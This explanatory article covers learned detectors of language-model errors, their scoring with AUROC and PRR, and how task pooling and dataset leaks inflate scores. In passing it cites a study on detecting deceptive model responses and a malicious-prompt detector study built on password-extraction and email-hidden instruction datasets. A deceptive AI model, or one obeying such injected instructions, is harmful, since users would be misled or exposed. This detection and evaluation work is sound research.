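# Testing learned detectors of model errors on datasets they were not trained on

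## Learned error detectors and how they are scored

A language model writes its wrong answers as fluently as its right ones. An error detector is a separate, much smaller program that scores how likely each output is to be wrong, so that a developer can attach a warning, withhold the answer or send the question to a person. To build a learned detector, also called a supervised detector, researchers label outputs as right or wrong and train a classifier to predict the label. Training-free detectors need no labeled examples. They compute a measure of uncertainty directly, for instance from the probability that the model assigned to its own words.

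Learned detectors usually score well on new examples from the datasets they were trained on. They tend to score much worse on other datasets, where training-free detectors often match or beat them. Researchers measure this gap by testing detectors on datasets not used in training.

### From a question to a warning

Suppose a user asks a model where Tiztoutine is, and the model replies that it is a town in the republic of Niger. Tiztoutine is in Morocco. Azaria and Mitchell used this example in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023) to explain that a model writes one word at a time and can't revise earlier words. Once it has written "the republic of", it can no longer finish correctly, because Morocco is not a republic.

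Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs*, set out a general recipe for catching such answers. The model answers every question in a dataset that already holds reference answers. A scoring function compares each answer with its reference, and the result becomes the correctness label; "Niger" against "Morocco" gives "wrong". The researchers then run question and answer through a model and record features, meaning numbers that describe its internal activations or its output probabilities. Next they fit a classifier that predicts the label from the features. In the simplest case it computes

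p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of features, the weights w and the constant b come from training, and σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. In everyday use there is no reference answer. The model replies to a new question, the software extracts the same features, and the classifier returns a score, say 0.83. If the developer has set the threshold at 0.5, the user sees a warning.

Every step after labelling treats the labels as true, but some are wrong. Liu and colleagues counted an answer to a factual question as correct if its word overlap with the reference reached 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such measures need very little computation, but Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) point out in their survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, that they often miss correct answers worded differently from the reference. Another option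 is to have a second language model judge the answers. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had Claude 4 Sonnet check names, dates and citations by web search. A human annotator agreed with it on 84% of 50 items. When the team planted 904 known errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages, the judge caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the untouched items. Human labels can also be wrong. Azaria and Mitchell's three judges all marked as false a sentence saying that Lima gets one hour of sunshine a day, although this is true in winter. The choice of label also affects how well a detector works on other data.

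Obeso and colleagues made Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, stop and decline to answer whenever the detector's score crossed a threshold. Without the threshold, the model attempted about 80% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, and got fewer than 30% of those right. A stricter threshold raised that accuracy, but reducing false answers by a meaningful amount also removed about half of the correct ones.

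### What learned detectors use as input

SAPLMA, the detector that Azaria and Mitchell built in 2023, remains a standard baseline. It is a probe, a small classifier whose input is a language model's hidden state. A hidden state is the vector of activations that the model holds for one token (a word or word fragment) at one layer. SAPLMA's neural network, which has layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, takes the hidden state for the last token of a statement and returns a probability that the statement is true. Azaria and Mitchell studied two models, OPT-6.7b and LLAMA2-7b, which both have 32 layers with 4,096 activations per layer.

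Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They built most of them from tables, pairing, for example, a true statement that hydrogen has atomic number 1 with a false one that it has atomic number 34. They trained the classifier on five topics, tested it on the sixth, and repeated this for each topic. Average accuracy was 71% with OPT-6.7b and 83% with LLAMA2-7b, compared with 50% for guessing. The best layers were the 20th and the 16th respectively, well before the last. To check for memorisation, they shuffled the labels at random, and the classifier then fitted only 62.5% of its training data, compared with 86.4% with the real labels. Both models are small by present standards, and short statements with one clear fact are an easy case. Later probes are based on the same idea but differ in the layer, the classifier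 and the tokens they use. Obeso and colleagues, for example, score every token and take the highest score within a name or date.

Attention weights offer another input. They record how strongly a model draws on each earlier token while it produces the next one. Kang and colleagues describe Lookback Lens, a 2024 detector that computes, for each of the model's attention heads, the ratio

attention to the supplied text / (attention to the supplied text + attention to the newly written text)

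and feeds the ratios into a logistic regression, the simple classifier given above. The design presupposes a source text, such as an article that the model has to summarise.

A further family measures how far an output lies from the training data in activation space. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, collect the hidden states of tokens from good answers and compute their mean μ and their covariance Σ, a matrix that describes how widely they spread in each direction. A new token with hidden state h then gets the Mahalanobis distance

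(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

A deviation counts for more in directions where the good answers vary less. The method averages the distance over the answer's tokens at every layer, condenses the layer averages into ten numbers, and fits a linear regression that predicts answer quality from them. Vazhentsev and colleagues call this detector SATMD. A variant, SATRMD, first subtracts the distance to background text, so that the result reflects closeness to good answers in particular. Other variants also use the probability that the model gave to its answer.

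### The training-free rivals

That probability is already a detector. Maximum sequence probability (MSP) multiplies the probabilities of all tokens in the answer, and a low product is a sign of a possible error. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) write the score as 1 − P(answer | question). An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a product of 0.36 and a score of 0.64.

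MSP makes long answers look suspect merely because it multiplies more probabilities for them. Six tokens at 0.8 each give a product of 0.26 and a score of 0.74, although the model was fairly sure of every token. Perplexity corrects for length by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities and converting back. It is 1.41 for the three-token answer and 1.25 for the six-token one, reversing their MSP ranking. Word frequency distorts both measures. Azaria and Mitchell found that OPT-6.7b gave "The Earth is flat" a probability about 18,000 times that of "The world is round and rotates". These distortions matter most for free-standing sentences. Short answers to a given question differ less in length and phrasing, and MSP is a strong rival there.

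Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. The model answers the question several times, and a program groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups. If five attempts place Tiztoutine three times in Niger, once in Algeria and once in Morocco, the entropy based on these counts is 0.95. Five identical answers give an entropy of 0, so the method misses a mistake that the model repeats every time.

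In self-assessment, the model judges its own answer. In one version, P(True), the model is asked whether its answer is true, and the score is the probability it assigns to the word "True". In another, it is asked to state its confidence as a number. Results depend heavily on the model. Liu and colleagues found self-assessment hardly better than chance for models with seven or eight billion parameters. In Kang and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o-mini, however, stated confidence was the best training-free score on TriviaQA, a dataset of trivia questions.

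| Detector | Access needed | Added cost per answer | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states (SAPLMA) | Internal activations | Very small | Yes |
| Attention ratios (Lookback Lens) | Attention weights | Small | Yes |
| Distance from good answers (SATMD, SATRMD) | Internal activations | About 5–8% more running time in the variants with MSP | Yes |
| MSP, perplexity | Token probabilities | Almost none | No |
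| Semantic entropy | Token probabilities; one version needs only text | Several further answers | No |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | One further pass | No |
| Stated confidence | Text only | A few more words or a short second reply | No |

Running time differs greatly between methods. Vazhentsev and colleagues measured 315–700% extra running time for methods that sample five answers. The weakness of learned detectors is that they need a model's activations, which companies that sell a model over the internet seldom expose. Liu and colleagues got around this by passing the question and the finished answer through a different, open model and taking the features from that model. For LLaMA2-7B's answers to TriviaQA questions, this worked slightly better than using LLaMA2-7B's own activations.

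### Two ways to score a detector

Take six answers with these detector scores, a higher score meaning more suspect:

| Answer | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Label | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | right | right |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector ranks a random wrong output above a random right one. Three wrong answers (A, C and D) and three right answers (B, E and F) make nine pairs. The detector ranks A above all three right answers, and ranks C and D above E and F but below B. So 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 pairs are in the correct order, and the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

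AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can compare detectors whose scores run on different scales, but it doesn't show where to set the threshold. When Azaria and Mitchell applied SAPLMA to 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written itself, one version reached an AUROC of 0.76 but classified only 64% of the sentences correctly with a threshold of 0.5. They used 30% of the sentences to find a better threshold, which averaged 0.88, and accuracy on the rest rose to 71%. A detector with a high AUROC can also miss many errors. Obeso and colleagues' best detector for Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.90 on long answers, but at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the sound items, it missed 28% of the fabricated ones.

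The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) starts from what a user gains by throwing suspect answers away. Reject the six answers one by one, most suspect first, and note the share of right answers among those still kept: 0.50 with all six, then 0.60, 0.50, 0.67, 1 and 1. The average, 0.711, stands in for the area under the rejection curve. An oracle that rejected the three wrong answers first would average 0.808, and random rejection stays at 0.5. The formula places the detector between the two:

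PRR = (AUC of the detector − AUC of random rejection) / (AUC of the oracle − AUC of random rejection)

Here the PRR is (0.711 − 0.5) / (0.808 − 0.5), or 0.68. A PRR of 0 means the detector is no better than random rejection, and a negative value means it rejects good answers more readily than bad ones.

AUROC needs a yes-or-no label. A summary or a long medical answer can be mostly right, and sorting it into one of two classes loses information. With a cut-off at 0.3, for example, answers of quality 0.31 and 0.95 count as equally correct. PRR averages quality over the answers kept, so it works with any graded measure. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) uses PRR for this reason, with AlignScore, a continuous estimate of how well an answer agrees factually with its reference.

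### New examples and new datasets

Learned detectors became popular because they take little compute and, on familiar data, often detect errors better than methods that need no training. A probe works on activations that the model computes anyway, so it can score an answer while the model is still generating it. Obeso and colleagues compared probes with semantic entropy on LongFact, a collection of prompts that ask for long, detailed factual answers. For Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, and a probe trained together with small added weights inside the model reached 0.90. A version of semantic entropy adapted to long answers reached 0.71. The training answers came largely from LongFact and an extended version of it, and the same judge labelled the training and test answers.

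Learned detectors do not always outperform methods that need no training, even on the kind of data they were trained on. On TriviaQA, Kang and colleagues found that SAPLMA had a higher PRR than semantic entropy, 0.73 against 0.65. Vazhentsev and colleagues, using a closely related Llama model, found the reverse on the same dataset, with PRRs of 0.52 for SAPLMA, 0.67 for semantic entropy and 0.69 for MSP. On GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, they found SAPLMA ahead of MSP, 0.60 to 0.38.

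All these figures come from in-domain tests, which use unseen examples from the same datasets as the training examples. An out-of-domain test uses data from a dataset, task or subject absent from the training data, and such tests differ in how much they change. Liu and colleagues tested new subjects by training on 40 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and testing on the other 17. The four-option format stayed the same. Azaria and Mitchell's held-out topics were also new subjects, mostly in familiar sentence patterns. Moving from TriviaQA to CoQA changes the dataset but keeps the task of question answering. TriviaQA answers are remembered facts of a word or two, while CoQA supplies a passage and has answers of varying length. Moving from question answering to summarization changes the task, and usually the subject matter and output length too. Many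 studies train on all datasets but one and test on the one left out, a design called leave-one-dataset-out.

A developer who installs a detector rarely knows which of these changes users will introduce. The available score is nearly always in-domain, meaning it was measured on new examples from the datasets the detector was trained on. The developer needs to know how well a good in-domain score predicts performance on a new dataset.

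## How shared data sources raise in-domain scores

Most in-domain scores come from a random split. Researchers shuffle a labelled dataset, train the detector on one part, often 80%, and test it on the rest. No example appears in both parts, so a detector that had only memorised its training examples would fail the test. The two parts are otherwise alike, with questions from the same source in the same prompt format. The answers have a similar style and length, about the same share of them are wrong, and the same people or program labelled them. A detector may learn any of these regularities in training, and they will still hold in the test.

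### Regularities that survive a random split

Suppose a dataset mixes trivia questions with news articles to summarise, and the model gets 20% of the trivia answers and 60% of the summaries wrong. A classifier that can only tell a summary from a trivia answer will beat chance at detecting errors in the test split, because the same two error rates hold there. Summaries and trivia answers are easy to tell apart because summaries are longer and their prompts may all begin with the same instruction.

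Labels can have a similar effect within a single task. If the labelling program marks correct answers as wrong when their wording differs from the reference, a detector can raise its score by flagging long-winded answers, because the same program labelled the test data. Researchers call features like long-windedness shortcuts when they predict the label in the training datasets but have no stable connection with error.

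A detector can also do well by picking out hard questions and ignoring the answers. Models tend to fail on the same questions, so a probe that has learned which questions one model gets wrong can predict another model's failures. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) compares probes on the activations of the model that answered with probes on the activations of a different model. The other model's activations worked just as well for two of three models on factual questions and for all three in mathematics. On questions where the models' results differed, the answering model's own activations gave a modest advantage for facts and none for mathematics. Similarly, the detector that Liu and colleagues built for LLaMA2-7B did slightly better with another model's activations.

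Difficulty is a legitimate clue that a model may be wrong, and a warning based on it can help a user. But the signs of a hard question in one dataset, such as an obscure name, may be little help in predicting errors in a dataset where the model has to summarise a text.

### Coverage

Coverage is the extent to which the training data represents the sources, formats and error types in the test data. A random split makes coverage nearly complete, which may be what a developer wants. For example, a company might label a few thousand answers from its own customer-service chatbot, train a detector on them and run it on the same chatbot the next month. Most of the questions, formats and mistakes will be familiar, so the in-domain score is a fair forecast of the detector's performance. Even relying on a shortcut does no harm as long as the shortcut continues to hold.

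An in-domain score overstates a detector's skill when someone reads it as a measure of how well the detector works on any data. For instance, a law firm might buy a detector because of its score, then run it on contract summaries, which it was not trained on.

Even with good coverage, some scores may not be useful. When a test set mixes several tasks, a detector can score highly by recognising which examples come from the task with the most errors. This might help someone decide which task needs more human reviewers, but it doesn't help a user judge whether a particular summary is sound.

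### The task mix in RAGTruth

A much-used dataset has this problem. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, collected nearly 18,000 responses from six language models that worked from supplied source material, an arrangement known as retrieval-augmented generation. The models had three tasks:

- question answering, using three retrieved passages for each everyday question;
- data-to-text writing, in which the model turns a restaurant's or bar's entry in a business directory into a short overview;
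- summarisation of news articles.

Two annotators read each response and marked every passage that the source contradicted or did not support. They agreed on 91.8% of responses. The directory entries are in JSON, a format of field names and values such as "WiFi: no", and the models handled it badly. For example, some took a missing value to mean "no". For LLaMA-2 7B, the annotators found at least one error in 86% of the overviews, 52% of the answers to questions and 46% of the summaries.

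The leading detector on this dataset was ReDeEP. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, started from the idea that a model goes wrong when it relies too little on the supplied text and too much on what it learned in training. They measure the first with selected attention heads. For each new token, they take the 10% of source tokens that a head attends to most, average their hidden states, and compute the similarity to the new token's hidden state. They measure the second with selected feed-forward layers, the parts of the network that seem to store facts, by how much each layer changes the model's prediction of the next word. The detector's score is

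α × (sum of the changes made by the feed-forward layers) − β × (sum of the similarities for the attention heads)

with positive coefficients α and β from a regression. One version works token by token and averages the results. The other compares larger chunks of text. Sun and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.733 and 0.746 for LLaMA-2 7B, for all three tasks together.

In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) compared these figures with those of a simple rule that flags every data-to-text overview and nothing else. The rule doesn't use the response, yet its AUROC was 0.712, just above SAPLMA (0.704) and almost level with a probe trained to predict semantic entropy (0.714). The correlation between score and label was also higher for the rule (0.449) than for either version of ReDeEP (0.398 and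 0.420).

### The arithmetic of the rule

The rule's score follows from the error rates alone. Its true-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of right outputs that it flags. If the three tasks are equally large,

true-positive rate = 0.860 / (0.860 + 0.516 + 0.460) = 0.47

false-positive rate = 0.140 / (0.140 + 0.484 + 0.540) = 0.12

With tied pairs counted as half, a rule that gives only two possible scores has

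AUROC = (1 + true-positive rate − false-positive rate) / 2 = (1 + 0.47 − 0.12) / 2 = 0.67

This is less than the reported 0.712. The difference comes from the error rates, not from task size, since Niu and colleagues chose 150 prompts from each task for the test set. The figures of 86%, 52% and 46% describe all of LLaMA-2 7B's outputs, most of which are training data. In the test set, the rates are 82%, 35% and 34%. These follow from the results of detectors that flagged every item, because the precision of such a detector (the share of flagged items that are wrong) equals the error rate.

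| Task | Wrong, all outputs | Wrong, test set | Right, test set | ReDeEP's AUROC (token version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-to-text | 86% | 123 | 27 | 0.395 |
| Question answering | 52% | 52 | 98 | 0.636 |
| Summarisation | 46% | 51 | 99 | 0.577 |
| All three | 62% | 226 | 224 | 0.732 |

These counts give a true-positive rate of 123/226 (0.544), a false-positive rate of 27/224 (0.121), and the reported AUROC of 0.712. The data-to-text task stands out more in the test set than in the full dataset, which helps the rule.

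The last column comes from Dubanowska and colleagues, who ran ReDeEP on each task separately. ReDeEP's AUROC is higher over all the data than on any single task. On the overviews it is below 0.5, so ReDeEP scored sound overviews higher than faulty ones more often than the reverse.

### How pooling raises AUROC

A detector can rank outputs poorly within every task and well across all of them because AUROC over pooled data is an average over two kinds of pairs. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) gives the formula for pairs of answers to the same question and to different questions. It holds for any grouping:

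pooled AUROC = (N_within × A_within + N_between × A_between) / (N_within + N_between)

N_within is the number of wrong–right pairs from the same group, and A_within is the share of those pairs that the detector orders correctly. N_between and A_between are the same figures for pairs from different groups.

For LLaMA-2 7B, the RAGTruth test set has 226 × 224 = 50,624 pairs of a faulty and a sound output. Only 13,466 of them (27%) compare outputs from the same task. The other 73% compare outputs from different tasks, such as a faulty restaurant overview and a sound news summary. The simple rule, which only recognises the task, scores exactly 0.5 within tasks, where all outputs tie, and 0.789 between tasks. The results for ReDeEP imply about 0.55 within tasks and 0.797 between them, so it was hardly better than the simple rule on the between-task pairs that make up most of its pooled score.

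Pooling can also raise the scores of training-free detectors, and the pooled groups can be questions or prompts. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* reports results for the logit gap, a certainty score computed from the model's own outputs. The logit gap ordered only 58.3% of pairs correctly when both answers were to the same question, compared with 80.1% when they were to different questions. About 99% of all pairs involved different questions, so the pooled AUROC was 0.799 and barely reflected the weaker performance on answers to the same question. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) tests scores for detecting deceptive responses. The result for one score on a Qwen model rose from 0.732 to 0.793 when the pool also included responses to prompts that had asked for falsehoods, because the pooled figure partly measures which prompt the model had received.

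The effect is larger when the error rates differ more. LLaMA-2 13B made errors in 95% of the overviews, 40% of the answers and 31% of the summaries, and the simple rule scored 0.809 on its outputs, compared with 0.818 and 0.824 for the two versions of ReDeEP. The effect also appears in models that make fewer errors. GPT-4 made errors in only 28% of the overviews, 4% of the answers and 8% of the summaries, and the rule still scored 0.776 on its outputs.

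### Do detectors use the task?

The rule and ReDeEP have similar scores, but this doesn't prove that ReDeEP or any other detector recognises the task. Dubanowska and colleagues therefore tested whether the task can be identified from the model's activations. They trained a logistic regression on LLaMA-2 7B's last-layer hidden state for the last token to tell whether the prompt belonged to the JSON task, and it reached an AUROC of 1.0 on the test set. A probe that reads these activations could thus apply the rule without error. Whether it does so depends on its training, but a classifier fitted to pooled labels is likely to give weight to such a feature.

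The scores by task suggest that learned detectors benefit when tasks are pooled. In the rerun by Dubanowska and colleagues, SAPLMA reached 0.749 on the pooled data, but only 0.570 on question answering, 0.548 on overviews and 0.596 on summaries. A plain logistic regression on hidden states, the simplest probe, reached 0.795 on the pooled data and 0.690, 0.656 and 0.638 on the separate tasks. It scored higher than ReDeEP, the leading method, on all three tasks. Some ability to detect errors therefore remains within a single task.

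The task mix can also distort the comparison between learned and training-free detectors. Sun and colleagues found that SAPLMA scored 0.704 on RAGTruth for LLaMA-2 7B, while perplexity scored 0.509. A detector that only recognised the JSON task would have had the same lead. On Dolly, a smaller collection of tasks with accurate source texts, perplexity did better than SAPLMA, scoring 0.683 against 0.537.

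Niu and colleagues reported their results separately for each task, so the problem arose later, when it became common to quote one figure for the whole dataset. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend comparing every new detector with simple rules like theirs.

### Moving the detectors to other data

The separate scores still come from familiar data. To test detectors on unfamiliar data, Dubanowska and colleagues first trained them on one RAGTruth task and tested them on another. The logistic regression scored between 0.45 and 0.56, compared with 0.56 to 0.60 on new examples from its own training task. All the tasks used the same labelling procedure, so labelling can't explain the difference, though the scores on the training task were already low. In one exception, SAPLMA did better on overviews after training on summaries (0.65) than after training on overviews (0.53).

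They then went from RAGTruth to SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. It resembles RAGTruth's question-answering task in that the model has to answer from a short text. One of the detectors reads the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, few of them active at once. These are the AUROCs for LLaMA-2 7B:

| Detector | RAGTruth to RAGTruth | RAGTruth to SQuAD | SQuAD to SQuAD |
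|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.795 | 0.514 | 0.686 |
| Random forest | 0.699 | 0.503 | 0.658 |
| Sparse-autoencoder classifier | 0.711 | 0.485 | 0.668 |
| SAPLMA | 0.749 | 0.552 | not reported |
| ReDeEP | 0.732 | 0.516 | 0.516 |

Most of the detectors trained on RAGTruth fell to about 0.5 on SQuAD. Three classifiers trained on SQuAD reached 0.66 to 0.69 there, so the activations contained usable information about errors, but the classifiers trained on RAGTruth failed to use it. Training only on RAGTruth's question-answering task did not help, as the logistic regression then scored 0.509. Transfer from SQuAD to RAGTruth was no better, with 0.45 for the logistic regression and 0.48 for the random forest. ReDeEP scored 0.516 on SQuAD whichever dataset it was trained on, so its weakness there is not a failure of transfer.

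ReDeEP depended on familiar data when Dubanowska and colleagues tested it on Dolly. It has few fitted parts, but someone has to choose its heads, layers and coefficients, and the best choice varies. For LLaMA-3 8B, settings tuned on Dolly scored 0.622 on Dolly, while settings tuned on RAGTruth scored 0.501. On RAGTruth, the choice mattered much less (0.723 with the Dolly settings, 0.754 with the RAGTruth settings). This would make sense if much of the RAGTruth score came from the difference between tasks, which is easy to detect with any settings.

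The fall to chance is somewhat harder to interpret than it looks, for two reasons. First, the definition of an error changed along with the data. RAGTruth's annotators counted any unsupported statement as an error, even one that might be true. For SQuAD, a larger model, LLaMA-3 70B, compared each answer with a reference. An answer that added a true but unsupported detail could therefore count as an error in RAGTruth but as correct in SQuAD.

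Some of the AUROCs also appear to be calculated from yes-or-no decisions instead of graded scores. For the logistic regression, AUROC and average recall are nearly identical in most of the results, and the sparse-autoencoder classifier has an AUROC of exactly 0.5000 in several tests where it flagged everything. An AUROC calculated this way falls to chance if all of a detector's scores move past the threshold on new data, even if their order is still informative. SAPLMA also flagged every SQuAD answer, but its AUROC of 0.552 evidently reflects how it ranked the answers, which makes it better evidence that the ranking was poor.

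### Answers placed in the prompt

In other datasets, the prompt holds both a correct and a wrong answer, a flaw that affects even a single task. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detectors on six datasets, mainly with Llama-3.3-70B, and found this flaw in four of the six. One of these is *HaluEval* (2023), for which ChatGPT wrote the wrong answers and a filter selected the difficult ones. A typical item asks which city two New York skyscrapers are in, and the invented answer is Albany. Reading both answers side by side is a very different task for a model from producing an answer itself.

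Hussain and Kantarcioglu used a text-similarity score to measure how much the wording alone reveals about which answers are wrong. The score compares the words in the wrong answer with those in the reference, giving more weight to rare words. They computed it without access to the language model, yet its AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a set of legal questions, 0.71 on the medical set MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite common misconceptions. Two detectors that depend on having the answers in the prompt reached 1.00 on HaluEval.

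This similarity score is a control and could not serve as a detector, because it needs the reference answer. A high value means that comparing the wording is enough to separate the labels. When the reference is in the prompt, hidden states can contain the result of this comparison, but a given probe does not necessarily use it. SAPLMA scored only 0.54 on HaluEval with both answers in the prompt.

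A rerun of HaluEval provides better evidence. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probe, DRIFT, reads how the hidden state changes between four of the model's upper layers. It scored 0.96 in the benchmark's usual format, but 0.62 when Llama-3.3-70B wrote its own answers. Some of that drop may occur because a model's own mistakes are probably harder to detect than falsehoods that another model wrote on request. Whatever the cause, the 0.96 score doesn't show how well DRIFT would do on a model's own answers.

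### Two probes that did well on HaluBench

One result in the same study favours learned detectors. On HaluBench, a set of questions from several fields including medicine and finance, DRIFT reached 0.915 and SAPLMA 0.911, and both averaged 0.88 over twelve language models. Detectors that need no correctness labels did much worse. SelfCheckGPT, which compares ten repeated answers, scored 0.54, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens scored 0.56, and P(True) scored 0.60. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe this group as near chance, which slightly understates its performance, since several of its members reached 0.67 or 0.68, but the two probes still lead by a wide margin.

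Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained on 80% of each dataset and tested on the other 20%. The interval around DRIFT's score is 0.889 to 0.938, so the result is unlikely to be luck, and the probes probably learned something that separates HaluBench's two labels and holds for unseen items. But this may not be a sign of error, because anything else that distinguishes the two classes is present in both the training and test data. Repeating the test with twelve models doesn't remove this doubt, since they all use the same dataset, constructed in the same way.

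The way HaluBench was built gives grounds for doubt. *Lynx* (Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues, 2024), which introduced HaluBench, describes it as a combination of six existing datasets. Four of these had no wrong answers, so GPT-4o made some by changing the reference answers just enough to contradict the source text. The largest part, about 10,000 of some 15,000 items, is HaluEval's question-answering set, for which ChatGPT wrote the wrong answers. Only the 900 items from RAGTruth contain mistakes that models made in the normal course of a task. Hussain and Kantarcioglu, however, treat HaluBench as a collection of freely written answers that a language model judged afterwards.

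A probe could therefore score well on HaluBench by recognising text that a model wrote or altered to be wrong. The similarity score also suggests this. Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that it is at chance on HaluBench, but their results table gives 0.77. Both probes score clearly higher than that, so simple differences in wording don't explain everything they learned.

For comparison, on RAGTruth, which contains natural mistakes, DRIFT scored 0.47 and SAPLMA 0.46, even though Hussain and Kantarcioglu had trained both on that dataset. Dubanowska and colleagues had obtained 0.749 for SAPLMA with a different model. The choice of tasks may explain part of the gap. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 items that they describe as news and question answering, and if they left out the restaurant overviews, the detectors had little difference between tasks to exploit.

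Hussain and Kantarcioglu also trained DRIFT on each dataset and tested it on all the others. After training on HaluBench, it scored 0.80 on HaluBench, lower than in the main experiment, and between 0.48 and 0.60 on the other five datasets. The best transfer between any two datasets was from HaluEval to HaluBench, at 0.725, and no other pair scored above 0.60. They attribute this to the two datasets having a similar format, although they classify the formats as different. A simpler explanation is that two-thirds of HaluBench comes from HaluEval.

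## Leave-one-dataset-out testing, step by step

Dubanowska and colleagues trained their detectors on one dataset and tested them on another. A developer who has several labelled datasets would normally train on all of them to cover more sources and error types. Leave-one-dataset-out testing estimates how well a detector built this way will work on data from a new source.

### The procedure

Let D be a collection of K datasets, D_i one of them, and f the detector. The score for D_i is

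LODO_i = Metric(f trained on D without D_i, D_i)

where the metric can be accuracy, AUROC, PRR or another measure. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, a study of detectors for malicious prompts, defines the method this way. The full procedure has eight steps:

1. Merge datasets that share a source, and count them as one.
2. Remove examples that appear, exactly or nearly, in more than one dataset.
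3. Set one dataset, D_i, aside.
4. Choose the layer, the classifier's settings and the threshold, using only the other K − 1 datasets.
5. Train the detector on those K − 1 datasets.
6. Run it on D_i and compute the score.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 for each of the other datasets.
8. Report all K scores.

Each pass through steps 3 to 6 is called a fold. Suppose a researcher has labelled a model's answers to TriviaQA, CoQA, SQuAD, GSM8k, HaluEval and HaluBench. Two-thirds of HaluBench comes from HaluEval, so the researcher treats them as one dataset, which makes K 5. In the first fold, the researcher trains a detector on the other four datasets and tests it on TriviaQA. The five folds produce five scores, each for a slightly different detector.

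These five detectors are used only for testing. *Developing clinical prediction models*, a guide for medical researchers, advises building the final model from all the data, and the same makes sense here. The five scores therefore estimate how well the method of building detectors works on a new dataset. For a fair estimate, each fold must follow the same steps as the final build, as *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* points out.

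Leave-one-dataset-out testing is easy to confuse with two other designs. Statisticians use "leave-one-out" for a test that omits a single example, which would keep the rest of that example's dataset in the training data. *Beyond In-Domain Detection* (2026), a study of hallucination detectors, uses the same term for training on one dataset and testing on five others. That design is single-source transfer, and its training data is much less varied than when only one dataset is left out.

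### Where information leaks in

A leak is any way the held-out dataset influences the detector before the test. Leaks usually raise the detector's score, and each of the first five steps can cause one.

The merging step depends on knowing where the data came from. Two of Fomin's 18 datasets, Mosscap and Gandalf, contain attempts to trick a model into revealing a password, and both give the model identical instructions. With Mosscap in the training data, a test on Gandalf would be close to an in-domain test, so Fomin merged them. Other cases need judgement. Fomin kept AdvBench and HarmBench separate, although both consist of harmful requests and detection was much worse when neither was in the training data.

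Duplicates can remain after merging. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) identified an example in Rotated MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which each domain is rotated by a different angle. The usual version uses the same 1,000 digits at every angle, so a classifier tested on a new angle has already trained on every test digit. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz avoided this by giving each domain its own digits.

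Fomin found 10.5% exact duplicates between datasets, all of them harmless prompts such as common instructions and email headers. Leave-one-dataset-out testing eliminates this leak only for copies within the held-out dataset, although Fomin writes that it eliminates the leak. If a prompt is in both Dolly and OpenOrca, holding out Dolly leaves the OpenOrca copy in the training data. Fomin also notes that removing duplicates would probably widen the gap between the protocols.

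The same question can appear in two datasets with different answers. Comparing whole examples would miss the match, yet a detector could still have learned that the question is hard. It is safer to compare the questions separately from the answers.

The most tempting way to leak information from the held-out dataset is to use it to choose the layer and settings. Researchers often run the whole test for several layers and report the best result. Fomin tried seven combinations of layer and token position for Llama-3.1-8B, and average accuracy on the held-out datasets ranged from 71.6% to 82.3%. No combination was best on every dataset. Moving from the last token of the user's message to the last token of the prompt raised accuracy on HarmBench from 43% to 65%, but lowered it from 71% to 29% on LLMail, a set of attacks hidden in emails. Picking the best combination separately for each held-out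 dataset would give an average of about 85%, but nobody could do this in practice because a new dataset has no labels to guide the choice.

Choosing the threshold can leak information about the held-out dataset in the same way. The best threshold in Fomin's tests was 0.01 for some datasets and 0.73 for another. On BIPIA, another set of hidden instructions, using the default of 0.5 instead of the best threshold lowered F1 by 17 points. F1 combines precision with the share of attacks caught. A researcher could recover those points by tuning the threshold on BIPIA, but a user with new data could not.

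Such choices can change which method appears to be best. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which is designed to ignore features whose link to the label varies between domains. One of their tests was Colored MNIST, in which the link between a digit's colour and its label changes between domains. When they chose settings on held-back examples from the training domains, the two methods tied at about 52% accuracy. When they chose settings on the test domain, IRM reached 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. They call the second procedure oracle selection and ask researchers to label such results clearly.

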